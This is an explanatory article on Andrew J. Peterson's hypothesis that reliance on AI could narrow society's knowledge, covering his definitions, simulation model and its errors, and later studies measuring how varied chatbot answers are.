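# Andrew J. Peterson on AI and the risk of knowledge collapse

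## Who Peterson is and what he means by knowledge collapse

Knowledge collapse is a hypothesis about what could happen to a society that gets much of its information from artificial intelligence. Andrew J. Peterson of the University of Poitiers, in France, set it out in 2024. He worries that AI makes common ideas so easy to obtain that people stop looking for rare ones, and eventually stop believing it is worth looking for them. This could happen even if every answer the AI gave were correct.

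The argument is mainly about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM picks up patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) argues that this output tends toward the center of a distribution. A distribution shows how often each item turns up in a collection. Suppose a pollster asked everyone on earth to name one animal and drew the answers as a curve, with the most popular in the middle. Dogs, cats and cows would form a tall hump in the center, and the curve would thin out on either side into tails of rare answers, such as a deep-sea worm.

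LLMs recall facts better when those facts appear often in their training text, and they struggle with obscure ones. Peterson says this is fine for most purposes because people usually want the common answer. But an LLM makes central knowledge almost effortless to find and leaves everything else as hard to find as before, so people search where it is easy. Common ideas then turn up more often in what people read and write, and rare ones less often. After a while, people may conclude that the rare ideas are missing because they were never worth much. In Peterson's computer simulation, making AI content 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than they were with no discount.

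### Peterson's other work and the history of the paper

Peterson's earlier research used computers to analyze political text. In *Classification Accuracy as a Substantive Quantity of Interest*, Peterson and Spirling (2018) trained a program to guess the party of British members of parliament from their speeches, and treated higher accuracy as a sign that the parties were further apart. Using 78 years of House of Commons speeches, they found contemporary British politics about as polarized as it was in the mid-1960s. Peterson was then a postdoctoral researcher in Geneva, and is now an assistant professor (*maître de conférences*) at Poitiers.

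The French archive HAL lists another of Peterson's AI papers, *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024), under Techné, a Poitiers laboratory for digital technologies in education. The paper examines how chatbots respond when users say what they plan to do. When told that a user was thinking of campaigning for Joe Biden, OpenAI's GPT-4o began with "That's great!"; for Donald Trump, it called campaigning "a significant decision". This difference suggests political bias, but for news sources, trustworthiness explained the models' praise and criticism better than ideology did. The models largely agreed on everyday ethical choices, though they praised and criticized users a great deal. Peterson found no evidence that they favored leaders from the country where they were built. Like his work on knowledge collapse, the paper deals with what chatbots do by default.

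Peterson posted the first version of the knowledge collapse paper on 4 April 2024 and a second on 22 April, which added an empirical part on how varied LLM answers are. *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025) appeared in the journal *AI & Society* on 19 January 2025 and later in its June issue. Five days after the first version was posted, Young (2024) summarized it on the technology site HackerNoon in *AI and the Problem of "Knowledge Collapse"*. The AI news site The Decoder also covered it, presenting it as a theoretical study and a warning against relying too heavily on AI-generated content.

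### The informal definition

Peterson begins by challenging the view that knowledge only grows. The view fits some fields well. By the paper's count, people knew one digit of π in 200 BCE, 16 in 1424 and about a hundred trillion recently. But much knowledge has also been lost, for example after the fall of the western Roman empire and during the decline of the Abbasid empire after 1258. Languages, religious beliefs and artistic practices have vanished without leaving a record.

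Peterson then defines knowledge collapse informally as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, together with a "narrowing in the perceived availability and utility of different sets of information". The perceptions matter because information affects what people do only if someone uses it. If everyone in a society thinks a trip to the archive costs too much or would turn up nothing useful, the papers there have no effect.

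The narrowing can happen over time or across what Peterson calls "technological representations", meaning a chain of machine processing. For example, editors might revise Wikipedia pages with AI, an AI might write an article from those pages, and a reader might then read an AI summary of the article. Each step can drop something, as in the game of telephone. The whole chain might take an afternoon, so knowledge collapse need not take generations of people.

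### Four kinds of knowledge

An appendix to the paper makes the idea more precise by separating four things that "what we know" can mean.

*Broad historical knowledge* is everything that communities of people have at some point shared and passed on in a regular way. In Peterson's example, a brilliant idea doesn't count if the person who had it was hit by a car before telling anyone. Peterson uses "knowledge" for beliefs of all sorts, including mistaken ones and ones that contradict each other.

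*Available current knowledge* is the part that people alive today hold or could get at. Peterson's example of the gap between the two is the Roman recipe for concrete, which builders once knew and later generations lost. (The loss may not be final. The study Peterson cites on this point, by Seymour and colleagues in 2023, proposes that a technique called hot mixing helps to explain the concrete's durability.)

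*Human working knowledge* is narrower still, covering only what people have in mind when they think, by analogy with working memory in psychology. Peterson illustrates the difference with a list of all the animals that have ever existed. Some animals that people once knew have died out and left no trace in any record or living memory, so they belong only to broad historical knowledge. All the world's biologists, working together with the internet and every other record, could compile the list that makes up available current knowledge. A survey that gave everyone on earth a day to name as many animals as they could would capture working knowledge, and its list would be shorter and full of repeats.

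Peterson thinks working knowledge is often the kind that matters, because people act on it. A doctor who suspects that an infection came from an animal will ask the patient about the species that come to mind, even though a specialist could find a longer list. Thomas Edison's team tried thousands of materials for the light bulb's filament. Peterson suggests that if bamboo had not occurred to them, a practical bulb might have come later, even though no knowledge about bamboo would have been lost.

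The *epistemic horizon* is the set of things that a community considers both possible to know and worth knowing. In economic terms, it is the information whose expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Peterson's example is traditional medicine. Researchers looking for a cure may never learn whether a remedy works because nobody has written it up in a scientific journal, because the people who know it speak a little-known language, or because the researchers think its chance of success is too small to justify the cost of investigating it.

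### The formal definition and its problems

Using these terms, Peterson restates knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of working knowledge and the epistemic horizon relative to broad historical knowledge. The appendix then gives a mathematical version. It represents knowledge as a distribution, p_true(x), that changes over time t, and says that collapse occurs when

lim (t → ∞) σ²(p_true(x)_t) = 0

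The symbol σ² stands for variance, the average squared distance of the items in a distribution from their mean. The wider the curve, the larger its variance. As the variance approaches zero, the curve narrows toward a spike over a single point, called a Dirac delta, where only one idea would be left.

This formula fits the rest of the paper badly, partly because of its choice of symbol. In the simulation, p_true is a fixed curve that represents everything there is to know, and a separate curve represents what the public believes. But in the formula p_true shrinks, which would mean there is less to know. The formula makes more sense as a statement about people's knowledge.

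The formula is also much stricter than the idea it is meant to capture. A society that lost nine tenths of its rare knowledge and then held steady would not meet it, because its variance would level off well above zero, though most people would call that a collapse. For the simulation, Peterson uses a more workable test, a large and growing distance between public knowledge and the truth, caused by vanishing tails and a growing center.

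The verbal definition has a different weakness. Broad historical knowledge includes everything any community ever shared, so it can only grow, while people can keep only a limited amount in mind. If "relative to" means a simple ratio, working knowledge will tend to shrink relative to historical knowledge even without AI. To attribute a narrowing to AI, one would have to show that the narrowing is faster or goes further than it would have without AI.

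### How it differs from model collapse

The term "knowledge collapse" echoes "model collapse", which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, in *The Curse of Recursion*, for what happens when developers train AI models on the output of earlier models. In early model collapse, the tails of the distribution disappear, because any finite sample misses some rare items and because a model only approximates its data. In late model collapse, the model settles on a narrow distribution that no longer resembles the original. Peterson reproduces an example in which successive generations of a small language model continue a passage about medieval church towers. The first model writes about architecture, with some confusion, and the ninth generation after it lists jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

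Later research gives a less dramatic picture. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that errors stay bounded if developers add synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it. But Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse*, a 2025 conference paper, that even a small share of synthetic data can keep a model from improving as its training set grows. Schaeffer and colleagues, in the 2025 position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions of the term and argued that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions about how developers handle data. Language models have kept improving through 2026, so the wholesale breakdown in the jackrabbit example has not happened. A slow loss of rare material is harder to rule out, because a model could lose much of it and still score well on most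 tests.

Knowledge collapse does not depend on how that debate turns out. People's knowledge could narrow even if the LLM never got any worse, provided that they relied on it heavily enough. The other difference is that people can choose their sources, whereas a model cannot choose its training data. If everybody neglects some area of knowledge, there should be more to gain by exploring it, and someone who notices this may be willing to make the extra effort. Much of Peterson's paper is about when this would be enough to prevent collapse.

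### Hallucination, echo chambers and information cascades

Peterson suggests that hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to present fiction as fact, may matter less than narrowness, since people can often correct a false claim about something concrete by looking it up. If a user asks, "What causes inflation?" and an LLM answers, "monetary policy", a fact-checker would have little to object to, because many economists give that answer and it is often a good one. But it leaves out the other main schools of economic thought, and a user who has never heard of them has no reason to ask about them. One such answer does little harm, but the concern is that millions of people will get the same one.

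Knowledge collapse differs from the echo chambers that social media is usually accused of creating. In an echo chamber, people mix with others who share their views and see only a narrow range of opinion. Because that range varies between groups, society becomes more divided, whereas knowledge collapse would draw everyone toward the same center. A closer precedent, which Peterson mentions in a footnote, is the fear after the Second World War that a handful of television channels would make everybody think alike. Echo chambers and knowledge collapse could still occur together. Peterson cites a 2024 paper by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, which found that LLM-based search tools may reinforce users' existing opinions.

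Information cascades are closer to the mechanism Peterson has in mind. In a cascade, people make decisions one after another, and each can see what the others chose but not their private evidence. After a few people have made the same choice, the next person may reasonably ignore their own evidence and follow, so nobody learns what that evidence was. This becomes more likely as evidence gets harder to gather. A cascade can happen without AI or any other easy source of information. Cascades add to Peterson's account by explaining why neglect might last. Newcomers assume that their predecessors would have collected rare knowledge if it had been valuable, so they take its absence as a sign that it was not.

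Peterson cites a historical parallel in Christian communities, which at times copied the texts they considered canonical and neglected or banned others. Readers then took the excluded works to be of little value. Historians know the early Christian teacher Basilides only through the writings of people who denounced him.

### Hard cases

By Peterson's definitions, a fact in an archive that nobody opens is still available current knowledge but no longer part of working knowledge. He calls such information "useless", which seems too strong, because an unread fact can be recovered. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900, but the paper, unlike the Roman builders' recipe, was still there when they looked for it. However, some of the biologists who rediscovered Mendel had already done similar experiments, so his paper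 saved them little work. While a fact goes unread, society can be almost as badly off as if it had been lost.

It is less clear whether specialization counts as knowledge collapse. Peterson notes that traditional hunter-gatherers could identify thousands of plants and knew their medicinal uses, while most people today know a few dozen and whether the grocery store sells them. He grants that this might be an efficient division of labor. His definition leaves open whether working knowledge means what a typical person has in mind or what everyone has in mind collectively, and a world of specialists could have little of the first but a great deal of the second. The sensible reading is probably that specialization is harmless as long as other people know that the specialists exist and think to ask them, so the doctor in Peterson's example has a problem only if they never think to call the researcher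 with the longer list.

Some beliefs deserve to die out, but Peterson counts false beliefs as knowledge, so even the disappearance of a quack remedy is a narrowing of knowledge. So is agreement on the value of π. If everyone held the same correct value, the variance of their beliefs would be zero, which is what the formal definition describes. Peterson's remarks on inflation suggest that he is concerned with questions that have no single verifiable answer, where losing alternatives is a real loss. The definition would be better if it were limited to such questions. Even then, someone would have to decide which questions qualify, and people often disagree about this in medicine and economics.

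Technology can also expand the knowledge available to people. Peterson points out that digitizing an archive may bring obscure sources to a wider audience, moving material from broad historical knowledge into available current knowledge. Digitization cannot recover what nobody wrote down, and a scanned page that no one searches for adds little more to what people know than a paper page stored in a box.

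Getting people to search for rare knowledge is difficult because a community cannot tell where its own epistemic horizon lies. Peterson compares this to estimating the risk of extreme events. If something happens that a model treats as almost impossible, people learn that the model was wrong, but until then they cannot tell whether it estimates such risks accurately or far too low. Similarly, people who have never come across a piece of rare knowledge have little basis for judging its value to them, and Peterson doubts that they can be relied on to look for it.

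## The simulation model and its results

Peterson tested the idea with a computer simulation of a community of 25 people. In each round, everyone chooses to learn something the slow way, learn it from AI with less effort, or learn nothing. The slow way stands for things like working through an archive or reading a whole book, and the AI option for reading an LLM's two-paragraph summary. A bell-shaped curve represents everything there is to know, and learning something means drawing a point from it at random. Peterson uses the simulation to explore when self-interest will lead enough people to keep making the effort to acquire rare knowledge.

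### One round, step by step

The curve, which Peterson calls the true distribution, is a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. It looks much like a normal curve but has slightly fatter tails.

**Choosing a source.** Anyone who pays the full price gets a full sample, a random draw from the whole true distribution. An AI sample is drawn from the same distribution with its tails cut off at a truncation limit on either side of the center. Its price is the full price multiplied by the discount rate, δ, so a rate of 0.8 means 20% off, and a lower rate means cheaper AI.

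People don't know what they will draw, so they go by an estimate, v̂, of what each kind of sample is worth. They multiply it by a personal number, their type Θ, which can stand for optimism about innovation or for ability. Types follow a lognormal distribution (μ = 1, σ = 0.5), so the typical person multiplies by about 2.7 and one in forty by more than 7. Peterson describes the choice in words. In symbols, if k is the price of a full sample, a person prefers it to an AI sample when

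Θ × (v̂_full − v̂_AI) > (1 − δ) × k

The left side is the extra reward people expect from the full sample, and the right side is what they would save by using AI. With no discount, the right side is zero, so everyone prefers the source they think is more valuable. As AI gets cheaper, people with low types switch to it first. But if the tails start to disappear from public knowledge, full samples should become more valuable, and some people should switch back.

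The community updates public knowledge by pooling its 100 most recent samples and estimating the true distribution from them. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over each sample and adds the bumps into a smooth curve. This curve is the public distribution.

**Paying the learners.** Each person's reward depends on how far their sample moved the public distribution toward the true one. Peterson measures the gap between two curves p and q with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves that don't overlap:

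H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √( ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

The value of a sample, which Peterson calls innovation, is the distance before it minus the distance after it:

I = H(p_public before, p_true) − H(p_public after, p_true)

If a sample cuts the distance from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, I is 0.1, and a person of type 2.7 earns 0.27.

**Updating beliefs.** Everyone sees the rewards from earlier rounds and adjusts their estimate for each source:

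v̂_t = v̂_{t−1} + η × (I_{t−1} − v̂_{t−1})

The learning rate, η, sets how fast they adjust. At 0.05, they close 5% of the gap between what they believed and what they saw. (The preprint prints this rule with a sign reversed.)

Some versions of the model add generations. At regular intervals, a new generation takes the current public distribution to be all there is to know. From then on, samples come from a distribution of that width, and the truncation limit shrinks in proportion.

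| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| People | 25 |
| True distribution | t-distribution, 10 degrees of freedom |
| Samples behind the public distribution | 100 most recent |
| Truncation limit | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Learning rate | 0.05 |
| New generation | every 10 rounds |
| Length of a run | 100 rounds |

### Why self-interest may not be enough

People in the model can make public knowledge worse, even though they earn more for samples that bring it closer to the truth, because the community adds every sample to the public distribution, whether or not it was any good. Peterson compares the individual to an inventor, who eventually finds out whether a patent makes money. The public has too little attention to evaluate each claim, so its consensus is the sum of all the voices.

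A full sample has a positive spillover when it improves the public distribution, which everyone shares. AI samples can have a negative spillover, because too many of them crowd the middle of that distribution and thin out its tails. Buyers weigh only their own reward against their own cost, so someone with a low type may sensibly buy a cheap sample of little value even if the community would be better off if they bought a full one.

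### Results

With the default settings and no discount on AI, the public distribution ended up 0.09 from the true one. The distance was 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper.

Peterson then varied the settings. Faster learning helped because people who updated quickly noticed that full samples had become more valuable, which could offset a larger discount on AI. When AI was only slightly cheaper, even slow learning did little damage. Truncating the AI's output at two standard deviations from the center had a minimal effect, whereas truncating it at 0.25 caused a large loss. Fatter tails made things worse mainly when AI was more than 30% cheaper. A normal curve, whose tails are thinner, gave results broadly similar to the default.

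The most important result is that cheap AI alone causes only a one-off loss of knowledge in this model. Without generations, the public lost at worst the tails beyond the truncation limit, and the distribution then stayed stable. Peterson says that it does not "collapse" in this case, because the problem does not get worse over time. The progressive narrowing that gives the theory its name also requires new generations who mistake the remaining knowledge for the whole.

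Adding generations sharply increased the distance, but it made little difference whether a new one arrived every 3, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. This is puzzling, because if each handover narrowed knowledge further, 33 handovers should do much more damage than five. Peterson's definition of collapse requires a distance that is large and still growing, but these comparisons use only the distance at the end of a run, so they don't show whether it was still growing or had leveled off.

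### A worked example

A simple calculation, which is not in Peterson's paper, gives a sense of what these distances mean. Take a normal curve p, remove everything more than c standard deviations from the center, and call the share of the area that remains m. The new curve, q, must also have an area of 1, so its height is p/m inside the limits and zero outside. Expanding the square in the Hellinger formula gives H² = 1 − ∫√(pq) dx. Inside the limits √(pq) equals p/√m, and the area under p there is m, so the integral comes to √m. Therefore

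H = √(1 − √m)

At c = 0.75, the default setting, about 55% of the area remains and the distance is 0.51. At c = 2, about 95% remains and the distance is 0.15. These figures fit Peterson's finding that an AI with a wide reach does little harm. The default is severe, since an AI that stops at 0.75 can never produce about 45% of what there is to know.

A community that used only this AI would be about 0.51 from the truth before any generational change. Peterson's distances of 0.22 and 0.40 are smaller, which suggests that many people in the simulation kept choosing full samples even when AI was half price.

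Cutting a normal curve at 0.75 also shrinks its standard deviation to about 42% of the original. Suppose a new generation mistook this narrower curve for the full one and again used only AI. If the curve kept its bell shape, the spread would fall to 17% of the original, and a generation later to 7%. After nine generations it would be less than a thousandth. This is an extreme case, because nobody ever buys a full sample, but it shows how a one-off loss could become a collapse as knowledge is repeatedly passed from one generation to the next.

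### Errors in the preprint

Some of the preprint's numbers are inconsistent. Peterson writes that the two discounts leave public knowledge "2.3 or 3.2 times" further from the truth. Dividing 0.22 by 0.09 gives 2.4, and rounding could explain the difference from 2.3. But 0.40 divided by 0.09 is 4.4, which is too far from 3.2 for rounding to explain. A ratio of 3.2 would need a distance of about 0.29, so either the ratio or one of the distances must be wrong. The abstract of the journal version repeats only the 2.3.

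The rule for updating beliefs appears in the preprint as

v̂_t = v̂_{t−1} + η × (v̂_{t−1} − I_{t−1})

which moves people's beliefs away from what they observe. Suppose someone thinks an AI sample is worth 0.10 and then sees one that was worth 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.05, the printed rule raises their estimate to 0.104, when it should fall to 0.096. Disappointing samples would make people keener on AI, and faster learning would make the collapse worse. Since Peterson found that faster learning helps, this is almost certainly a misprint and not a fault in the simulation. The scripts behind the simulation figures are public, in Peterson's *knowledge-collapse* (2025), so readers can check which sign the program uses.

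Another slip is only notational. The preprint's formula for innovation has a minus sign where the first Hellinger distance needs a comma. The journal text differs from the preprint at least in its wording. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes the journal's definition as referring to "technological iterations", where the preprint has "technological representations". Equations from the preprint are therefore worth checking against the journal version before reuse.

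### What the 2.3 figure measures

The figure compares AI at full price with AI at 20% off, so neither case shows a world without AI. Even with no discount, people buy the occasional AI sample, just often enough to learn that it is worth less.

The figure "2.3 times further from the truth" describes an error in proportions, with too much weight in the middle of the distribution and too little at the edges. It does not mean that people hold 2.3 times as many false beliefs, because every AI sample in the model is a genuine part of the true distribution. The ratio also depends on how distance is measured. Some statisticians use the square of the Hellinger distance, and by that measure the same result would be more than five times further from the truth. Part of the 0.09 baseline would remain even if nobody used AI, because an estimate from 100 samples is never exact.

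It is also unclear what a 20% discount corresponds to in real life. In the model, its effect depends on how the price of a full sample compares with the rewards, and the preprint's table of settings gives no value for that price. LLMs have made some answers almost free, which would be a discount of far more than 20%, but the time a reader saves by asking a chatbot doesn't translate directly into δ. Peterson uses the numbers to "get a sense of the size" of the effect under fixed settings, which he didn't estimate from data. The 2.3 figure shows that a modest discount can outweigh people's incentive to look for rare knowledge under one set of assumptions, but it doesn't estimate how much real knowledge has narrowed or will narrow.

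### Is knowledge a curve?

Peterson calls the distribution "simply a metaphor", in answer to the objection that knowledge doesn't lie along a line with a single middle. He doesn't claim that truth has this shape. He chose the distribution because its properties are well known and it has both a large center and long tails, and he notes that research on model collapse uses similar curves.

This is a fair defense of the model's qualitative lessons, such as the value of noticing what is missing, but a weaker defense of the 2.3, because a number derived from a metaphor is hard to apply elsewhere. The simplification doesn't necessarily exaggerate the danger, though. If knowledge had two independent dimensions and AI cut both at 0.75, only 30% of it would remain, and the formula above would give a distance of 0.67 instead of 0.51.

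Peterson's model also keeps the true distribution fixed, whereas real facts change. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) tested the effect of changing facts by training a small language model on statements about which of 50 cities each of 2,000 invented people lived in. In each generation, 30% of the training text was fresh and the rest came from the previous model. When nobody moved, the model named the right city for 19% of people, compared with 55% for a model trained only on fresh text. When each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations, accuracy fell to 12%, and the model named a former city for another 8% of people. Copying therefore leaves people with outdated beliefs as well as missing ones, and Peterson's model can represent only the missing ones.

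### Does AI only cut off the tails?

In the simulation, AI only makes central knowledge cheaper. It can't translate an obscure text or find the right box in an archive, either of which would lower the price of a full sample. If AI cut both prices by the same percentage, δ would stay at 1 and central knowledge would lose its price advantage. The model therefore depends on the assumption that AI lowers the price of common knowledge by a larger percentage than the price of rare knowledge. That is plausible for someone who asks a chatbot a quick question, but less so for a historian who uses one to search thousands of scanned letters.

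The sharp cutoff is another simplification. A real LLM might mention rare ideas less often without omitting them entirely, in which case some of the tail would survive even among people who used only the LLM.

Peterson also uses distance from the truth as a proxy for how well off a society is, which ignores what people save by using cheap AI. The omission matters because of Rogers' paradox, a 1988 result about copying. Copying spreads because it is easier than learning things firsthand, but copied knowledge goes out of date, and the population eventually ends up no better off than if nobody had copied. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found the same equilibrium in simulations where people could copy from an AI.

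In Le's version, suppose a right answer is worth 1, the effort of finding it yourself subtracts 0.3, and 5% of facts change in each generation. If all the training text comes from people, about 12% of them keep finding answers themselves, and the rest ask an AI that is right 70% of the time. The average payoff is 0.70, exactly what it would be without the AI, but only about 74% of people's answers are right, compared with all of them without the AI. People know less but are no worse off, because the effort they save makes up for the mistakes. A growing distance from the truth is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the comparison also includes what people gained.

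### Can the public filter what it hears?

The assumption that the public absorbs every sample equally is probably about right for social media but too pessimistic for a scientific field with reviewers and reference works. Le finds that if people can check an AI's answer at a loss of 0.05 in payoff, and look up the truth themselves when the answer fails the check, the average payoff in the example above rises from 0.70 to about 0.93. The habit of checking is stable, and it is worthwhile as long as each check reduces the payoff by less than 0.21. Le derived and simulated these results but did not test them on real users.

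However, this kind of checking catches wrong answers, and the AI samples in Peterson's model aren't wrong. To restore the tails, the public would have to notice what was missing, which is harder. Peterson mentions that people who knew they were drawing from a truncated curve could reconstruct the full one with a standard statistical method, but says there is no known way to do this with real AI output. A community could still give less weight to material it knew came from AI, but the simulation doesn't include that option.

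The model assumes that people learn exactly how far each sample moved public knowledge toward the truth, which nobody could know in real life. A scholar who spends a year in an archive may wait decades to find out whether the result mattered. With feedback this poor, people would be slower to notice that rare knowledge had become valuable than they are in the model, and Peterson's results suggest that slower learning makes the narrowing worse.

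### Would newcomers mistake the public view for the whole?

The collapse depends on this assumption more than on any other. It is a strong assumption, because newcomers who pay the full price still sample from the narrowed curve they inherited, so they can't reach the lost tails. Under this rule nobody could have rediscovered Mendel's work, since his paper would have disappeared as soon as a generation had ignored it.

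Peterson also lets the generations represent steps in a chain of AI processing. This makes the assumption easier to accept, since a program that summarizes a summary has no access to the original. People can be part of such a chain without realizing it. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best movies of all time and then writes the article without further help. A detector of AI text would not flag the article, even though the list came from ChatGPT.

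Even so, few real chains are completely closed. *tail collapse*, an online note about the similar problem in AI training, shows that the spread of a normal curve shrinks toward zero if each generation fits a new curve only to samples from the last. The note calls such setups "highly artificial" because developers don't train models this way. Le measured how much a little outside material helps, using simple language models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After 12 generations of training only on earlier models' output, the training text contained 20% of its original rare words. The decline stopped when each generation's text included fresh material, and the figure after 12 generations was 49% with 10% fresh text and 75% with 30%.

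Peterson's simulation has no equivalent of this fresh text once a new generation has taken over. If a few newcomers in each generation went back to the original sources, the narrowing would probably stop eventually too, though perhaps only after much of the rare knowledge was lost.

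## Evidence on whether AI output is narrow and narrows further

The results of Peterson's simulation depend on two assumptions about real AI. One is that an LLM returns the center of human knowledge and leaves out the tails. The other is that this loss compounds, because people and other AI systems then draw on AI output. In 2024 Peterson made a first attempt to measure how varied chatbots' answers were. Other researchers have since run larger tests on newer models, and some have also studied whether the loss compounds.

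### Peterson's philosophers

Whether an answer is narrow depends on what counts as broad, and Peterson offers four standards for this. The strictest gives every possible item an equal chance of appearing, and the weakest requires only that each item has some chance. The two in between base the chance on the task, so that a doctor's list of possible infections starts with the common ones, or on the size of the groups of people involved.

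Peterson asked two small models to list twenty languages, 100 times each. Sign languages came up once and Italian 508 times, although about 72 million people use a sign language and 68 million speak Italian. The comparison is a little unfair, since there are more than 300 sign languages and only one Italian. But Tamil, with 87 million speakers, came up only 58 times.

In his main test, Peterson asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B what human well-being depends on, a question with no agreed answer. He used five versions of the prompt. In the plain version, he asked what philosophers say. In three others, he asked for "diverse" philosophers, for as many diverse philosophers and traditions as possible, and for a list of twenty names. In the last, he asked for up to twenty names from a particular region, such as China or the Islamic world, and repeated this for 34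 regions. He matched the answers to a reference list of 2,693 thinkers and schools of thought, which he had compiled from the models' own answers and the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*.

Peterson scored the answers with Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat:

H′ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all mentions that go to name i. The score is zero if every mention goes to the same name, and it rises as the mentions spread out. Pielou evenness divides it by the highest score possible, ln(2,693), so a value of 1 would mean that all 2,693 names came up equally often. Peterson published scores for three of the four models:

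| Prompt | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| "Diverse" philosophers | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| As many diverse as possible | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| List of twenty | 0.57 | no score | 0.50 |
| List from a named region | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Raising e to the power of H′ converts each score into the number of equally common names that would produce the same diversity. By that measure, Claude's answers were as varied as a list of about 55 names for the plain question and about 1,100 for the region prompt. Across all the answers, Aristotle got 4,779 mentions and Avicenna, one of the most influential philosophers of the medieval Islamic world, got 83. Peterson grants that Aristotle is a good answer to this question.

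Adding the word "diverse" to the prompt lowered all three scores. The drop was large for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the equivalent of 77 names to 19. Perhaps the word triggers a stock list of diverse philosophers, which would be less varied than the names the model produces without it.

The high scores for the region prompt are weaker evidence of diversity than they appear, because they pool answers from 34 regions that Peterson supplied. Suppose a model gave the same twenty names every time it was asked about a given region, and no name appeared under two regions. Its pooled answers would contain 680 equally common names, for an evenness of 0.83, which is almost as high as the real models scored. The prompt also only helps users who already know which regions to ask about.

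The test's main weakness is its lack of a human comparison. An introductory philosophy course would probably also mention Aristotle more often than Avicenna, so we can't tell from the scores whether someone who switches to a chatbot sees a narrower range of ideas than before.

### Chatbots against web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models with Google. The models were released between November 2022 and August 2025 and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. The 155 topics included general ones, like marriage and nuclear weapons, and people and events from 12 countries. The researchers asked about each topic in 200 ways and collected 1.7 million answers.

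They then used an LLM to break the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims as equivalent only if each implied the other. This strictness matters because a common shortcut, comparing texts by general similarity of meaning, can miss a contradiction. The shortcut rated "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its denial as 94% similar.

The final score is e to the power of H′, the same conversion as in the philosophers example, so a source with twice the score is effectively twice as varied. A varied source needs more sampling before its rare claims appear, so comparing equal numbers of claims would understate how much more varied it is than a repetitive source. The researchers therefore trimmed the models' samples until each covered about the same share of the claims that model would produce.

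Every model's output was less varied than the top 40 Google results. GPT-5 came closest, with an average score of 2,621 against 3,110 for search, so search was 18.7% more varied. This is a minimum, because the researchers trimmed the search results less than the models' answers. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and says GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but that figure should be 15.7%. For most models the gap was much wider. Wright and colleagues estimate that a typical model answering from memory scores about 940, less than a third of the search score.

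Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Wright and colleagues present this as evidence against knowledge collapse. The finding partly supports them, because in Peterson's simulation AI does less damage when its output extends further from the center. But his theory is about what people end up knowing, which also depends on how heavily they rely on AI.

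Larger models produced less varied output. Medium-sized models scored about 910, small ones 219 points higher and large ones 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat it more. Some of the small models' variety could also be error, because the score counts false claims as well as true ones and small models tend to make more mistakes.

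Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model with the question, added about 656 points on average. Topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than others. The gain was larger where the search results were more varied. The researchers ran their searches from the United States. For five of the eight countries they checked, the models' English answers reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one, and for none did they reflect the local-language one significantly more.

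The study compares what a whole population could see from each source, but no one person asks a chatbot the same question in 200 ways or reads 40 web pages about marriage. Someone who only ever opens the first search result might learn more from a chatbot. The study also provides little evidence about truly obscure subjects, which matter most to Peterson, because each topic needed a reasonably developed Wikipedia article.

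### Which ideas go missing

*Narrowing the Horizon*, from King's College London, tracked which ideas disappear during post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw "base" model into a helpful assistant. A diversity score doesn't show this. The researchers asked eight families of open models for the best solution to climate change, wording the question in 64 ways and asking each version 50 times, then sorted the answers into 48 topics.

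After post-training, renewable energy appeared far more often in the models' answers, while social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power appeared less. In answers to similar questions about poverty and homelessness, universal basic income and retraining became more common, and landlord reform and pension reform became less common.

The paper's claim that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear overstates the change, because the number is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a base model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to about 92%, which is between four and five times as often. Some of the narrowing may also come from the questions, since a prompt that asks for the best approach "in a sentence" leaves little room for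 a second idea.

Nuclear power is surprising to find among the ideas that were mentioned less, because it is well known. Newer commercial models, including GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku, mentioned it much more often, though they tended to cut political and economic alternatives even further. Post-training seems to favor some ideas over others for reasons besides how common they are. Peterson's simulation doesn't account for this, because its AI drops ideas only for being far from the center.

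### When AI finds its own writing

Narrow answers do more harm if they feed back into the sources that AI draws on, and there are signs that they do. *RAG Collapse* ran an AI-text detector on the web pages that ChatGPT cited for a set of test questions, many about the best products or places. The detector classed 39% of the pages as AI-generated in January 2026 and 43% in June.

The researchers, who work at Graphite, which has a tool for tracking AI prompts, then simulated what might happen next. They had a model answer a question ten times using real web pages. They then had it expand one of the answers into an online article, added the article to the sources, and asked the question again. When they asked GPT-5.2 for the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, its ten answers named different people at first. After five rounds of this, all ten named the same people.

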